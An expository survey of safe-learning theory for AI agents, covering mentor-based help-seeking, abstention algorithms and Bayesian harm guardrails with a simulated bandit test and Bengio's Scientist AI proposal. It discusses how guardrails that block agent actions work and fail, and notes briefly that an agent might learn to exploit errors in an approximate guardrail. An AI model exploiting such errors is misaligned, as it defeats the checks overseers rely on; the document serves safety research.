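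Goldwasser and colleagues (2020) studied abstention on arbitrary test inputs when the learner receives those inputs in advance, without their answers. The learner can then check whether the rules that fit its training data give different answers on those particular inputs. But if 30% of the tables have a vase and the rules give different answers on all of them, the learner must abstain on that 30% or risk errors. A robot that encounters tables one at a time doesn't have the inputs in advance.

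### When nobody can learn from mistakes

KWIK learners depend on someone to supply the answers they lack. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* uses the "Heaven or Hell" problem to show why an agent may be unable to choose safely without that help. One of the agent's two actions leads to a reward of 1 at every later step and the other leads to a reward of 0 forever, but the agent cannot tell beforehand which is which.

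If a coin toss decides which of two actions is the good one, every strategy loses half the available reward on average. A perfect estimate of epistemic uncertainty would not help, because the agent is completely ignorant about both actions. Pessimism gives it no reason to prefer one over the other either. The agent needs a safe alternative, prior knowledge or someone to ask.

Most proofs in reinforcement learning assume that the agent can recover from any error, for example because the environment resets. In others, the agent is compared only with what it could still have achieved after its earlier errors. An agent trapped where all actions are equally bad therefore counts as performing perfectly, even if its own error trapped it there.

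Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, give the agent a mentor. At each step, the agent either acts or asks what the mentor would do. Every action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe, which the agent never observes, and

chance of surviving the whole task = product of the chances at every step

The agent's regret is the mentor's chance of surviving minus the agent's. The aim is for both the regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks for help to approach zero as the task gets longer.

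The agent must be able to apply what it learns in one situation to others like it. Plaut and colleagues call this local generalization. If the mentor would choose action a in situation x and action a′ in situation x′, then

| safety of a in x − safety of a′ in x | ≤ L · distance(x, x′)

where L is a constant. Copying the mentor's action from a nearby situation can therefore do only a little harm.

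This assumption alone is not enough. Plaut and colleagues prove that if requests become rare, the worst-case regret approaches 1, so the agent almost certainly causes a catastrophe that the mentor would have avoided. Their proof divides the possible situations into many sections, each with its own safe action, so that the agent learns nothing about the other sections from an answer in one.

Suppose there are 10,000 sections, a million steps and 1,000 requests, and L is 1. At least 9,000 sections never get a request, and the agent guesses wrongly in about half of them. In this construction, a wrong guess has on average only a 1 in 40,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, but the agent makes about 450,000 of them, so its chance of survival is roughly 0.001%.

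To rule out such cases, Plaut and colleagues also require the mentor's policy to belong to a known class that is simple enough to learn when errors are harmless. In their algorithm, a standard learning method keeps a weight for each candidate policy, lowers the weights of those that contradict the mentor, and proposes an action. The agent then looks for the nearest past situation in which the mentor chose that action, and asks the mentor for help if that situation is too far from the current one. It also asks at random occasionally, which keeps the weights up to date.

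The learning method limits the number of mistakes, and the distance check limits the harm each one causes. Together they make the regret and the request rate approach zero in the long run.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* extends the result from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward, in environments with infinitely many states and no resets. The agent's average reward approaches the mentor's. The proof relies on the agent never observing how safe its actions were. The agent therefore behaves the same way whichever risks are real, so one guarantee covers all those risks, including the risk of reaching states that the mentor would have avoided.

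The convergence can be extremely slow when many features are needed to describe a situation. The table shows how many times longer a task must be to halve the bound on the request rate, ignoring logarithmic factors.

| Number of dimensions | Plaut and colleagues | *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 16 |
| 2 | 1,024 | 64 |
| 10 | 4.4 trillion | 4.2 million |

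These are worst-case bounds, so an agent may become independent much sooner. But with ten dimensions, they offer little reassurance about any task of realistic length.

### The distance that the agent must know

The mentor theorems assume that the agent can detect unfamiliar situations. It must be able to compute the distance to the nearest relevant past case, though it doesn't need to know L or how to describe a situation in numbers. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* calls local generalization "vital" because it makes this detection possible. In his research agenda, Plaut acknowledges that computing these distances perfectly is "unrealistic" and suggests a noisier model of detection for future work.

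The distance must also reflect differences in danger, which raw measurements may not capture. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* gives the example of spots on an X-ray. Normally, a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot carry similar risks of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, a good description would have to place the two spots far apart. Similarly, the coffee robot needs a distance measure that puts a table with a vase far from a clear table, even if the two images differ in only a few pixels.

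The detectors tested so far often lack such a measure. For example, a distance based on the features of the classifier trained on airplanes, cats and trucks hardly separated dogs from familiar images. Plaut considers it an open question whether ordinary out-of-distribution detectors compute anything like the distance the theorems require. The theorems show that such a distance would be enough when combined with a mentor and a simple class of policies, but they don't show how to obtain the distance.

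### Abstaining without a mentor

Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, replace the mentor with a safe option to do nothing. Their agent already has a policy that works in familiar conditions. For each input, it can either commit by following that policy or abstain and earn 0. Committing earns at most 1, but the possible loss is unlimited. When the agent abstains, it doesn't find out what committing would have earned.

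Liaw and Plaut measure how unfamiliar an input is by its distance from a single point that represents fully familiar conditions. They assume that committing is worthwhile at that point and that the reward for committing changes by at most L per unit of distance. Here, regret is the reward the agent loses compared with always making the better choice.

They prove that some caution is necessary. An agent that always commits on its first step can have infinite expected regret if the average distance of the inputs is infinite. But caution can't solve every case. Suppose all the inputs in a task of T steps lie at distance T. Committing might earn a reward of 1 on every input, or its reward might fall with distance at a steady rate L, and the agent can't tell which without trying. If it commits even once, it risks a loss of about L · T, but if it always abstains, it may give up a total reward of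 T.

Liaw and Plaut's algorithm abstains whenever the distance exceeds ln T, which is about 14 for a million steps and 21 for a billion. It divides the area inside this limit into small cells. In each cell, the agent commits until the results show that committing there is harmful, and then abstains in that cell permanently. The algorithm allows mistakes inside the limit because the assumption about L keeps the harm from each one tolerable.

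If the inputs are independent draws from a fixed source, the average regret per step approaches zero. With n dimensions, the total regret is at most of the order of

T^((n+1)/(n+2)) · (ln T)^(n+1) + T · (share of inputs beyond distance ln T)

The second term is the loss from abstaining far from familiar conditions. The first term is large even for a simple problem. An agent that always abstains loses at most T, and when n is 2, the first term doesn't fall below T until about 10²⁰ steps, ignoring constants. At realistic lengths, then, the theorem doesn't show that the algorithm does better than always abstaining. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that the bound is most meaningful in low dimensions.

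Here too, the proof assumes that the agent can detect unfamiliar inputs, since it must know their distances. The agent must also know L and the amount of noise in the rewards. The robot's description of the table must make the loss grow gradually as the vase becomes relevant. As with the penalty for linear models, a robot whose features leave out the vase gets no protection.

### Guarantees from a posterior

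Bayesian methods don't need a separate measure of distance, because disagreement among hypotheses shows where the agent is ignorant. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent uses this disagreement to choose its actions. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) uses it to build a guardrail, a check that blocks an agent's proposed action if the estimated probability of harm is too high.

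The problem is like that of a committee in which one unknown member has the correct theory of the world. Averaging the members' estimates of harm can hide the warning of the one who is right. Taking the highest estimate is safe, but a single far-fetched theory could then block every action. The guardrail therefore also accounts for how plausible each theory is.

Suppose three theories have posterior probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%, and the chance that reaching through the vase does harm is 1% under the first, 50% under the second and 100% under the third. The average weighted by posterior probability is 6.4%. One version of the guardrail multiplies each theory's posterior probability by its chance of harm and uses the chance of harm from the theory with the highest product. The products are 0.009, 0.045 and 0.01, so it uses the second theory's 50%. If the limit is 10%, this guardrail blocks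 the reach, which a guardrail using the average would allow.

Bengio and colleagues prove that after enough independent observations from one source, this estimate is never lower than the true probability of harm. The theorem doesn't give the number of observations needed. It also doesn't apply to most agents, because their actions affect what they observe next, so their observations aren't independent.

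A second version works without that condition. It starts from the fact that evidence rarely counts heavily against the truth. Let w be the prior probability of the true theory. Then

probability that the true theory's posterior ever falls below δ · w ≤ δ

This is because the inverse of this posterior never rises on average. Bengio and colleagues compare it to a share price that offers no expected profit. If the price had more than a 1% chance of ever multiplying by 100, an investor could profit on average by buying and waiting for that rise.

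The guardrail ranks the theories by posterior probability. It keeps each theory whose probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. It then uses the highest estimate of harm among the theories it keeps. If α is smaller than δ · w, the true theory stays in this group at every step with probability at least 1 − δ. As long as it stays, the guardrail never underestimates the harm. If w is 1 in 1,000 and δ is 1%, α must be below 0.00001, so the guardrail has to keep some very improbable theories.

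This result is a variant of an earlier theorem by Cohen and colleagues. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's cautious imitator asks for help when its leading models disagree, and its guarantee needs a similar condition. As long as the true model of the mentor is among those leading models, the imitator is never more likely than the mentor to carry out a harmful sequence of actions without asking. If the mentor would break a vase in 1 of 10,000 tasks, the imitator would break one without asking in at most 1 of 10,000.

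Both guarantees assume that the prior gives the true theory some weight. If it has none, no amount of data will bring it into the group, and the remaining theories may all predict that reaching through a vase is harmless. The set of theories must therefore include at least one, the true one, that correctly predicts the harm. This is still less than the mentor theorems assume, where the known distance gives the agent a ready-made detector.

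### An exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. Each arm had ten visible yes/no features. A hidden rule, one of 1,024 possible rules, determined which features added to the reward. A reward above a certain level made the machine explode and ended the game, so the agent had to seek high rewards without exceeding that level. Each of the 10,000 games lasted at most 25 steps.

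With a very small α, the guardrail prevented most explosions by rejecting nearly every action, so the agent earned little reward. With α near 1, the guardrail rarely intervened, so explosions were frequent. At values in between, the agent performed much as it did with a guardrail that used the average estimate of harm, though it sometimes earned less reward and caused more explosions. A 95% guarantee would require an α below about 0.00005 in this experiment, because each rule starts with a probability of 1 in 1,024.

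At larger values of α, the guardrail overestimated the risk more often than the theorem required, which made these values look safer than they were. The overestimates were mainly for fairly harmless actions, and the guardrail usually underestimated the risk of actions with a 50% chance of causing an explosion.

Even a perfect estimate of each action's risk is not enough to keep a long task safe. One guardrail in the test used the true rule, but with a risk limit of 10% per action it still allowed many explosions. An agent that takes a 10% risk at each of 25 steps has a 93% chance of causing at least one explosion. Designers would have to set the limit according to the length of the task.

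### Objections to the Bayesian approach

Bengio and colleagues list several obstacles to practical use. One is that some simple theories fit any amount of data and still predict harm from harmless actions, so the proofs do not limit how cautious the guardrail may become. They suggest that a mentor could demonstrate harmless behaviour, as in Cohen and Hutter's design.

The posterior is also hard to compute. Plaut and colleagues used distances because Bayesian inference is intractable in complex environments, though they think it is too early to give up on it. Bengio and colleagues propose training neural networks to approximate the posterior and to search for cautious theories. These networks make errors, and an agent that proposes actions might learn to exploit them, just as an optimiser can exploit errors in an ensemble penalty.

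Bengio has since developed a broader proposal, Scientist AI, at LawZero, an organisation he founded. The proposal centres on a system that has no goals of its own and is trained to estimate whether statements are true. This system could serve as a guardrail for other AI systems. In an April 2026 interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin, Bengio said that he had found mathematical conditions under which the chance of the system doing harm of its own accord becomes vanishingly small, and that a paper with the proof for the guardrail version was still to come.

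Wiblin reports that critics doubt the approach would be as solid in practice as in theory, and fear it will arrive too late given how fast leading AI systems are advancing and how much is being spent on them. Bengio replies that readers will be able to judge the conditions for themselves, and that the stakes justify trying several approaches even without certainty of success. His 2024 paper with Cohen and others leaves open how a guardrail should account for errors in a trained approximation, so the paper's bounds do not yet apply to a guardrail that relies on one.
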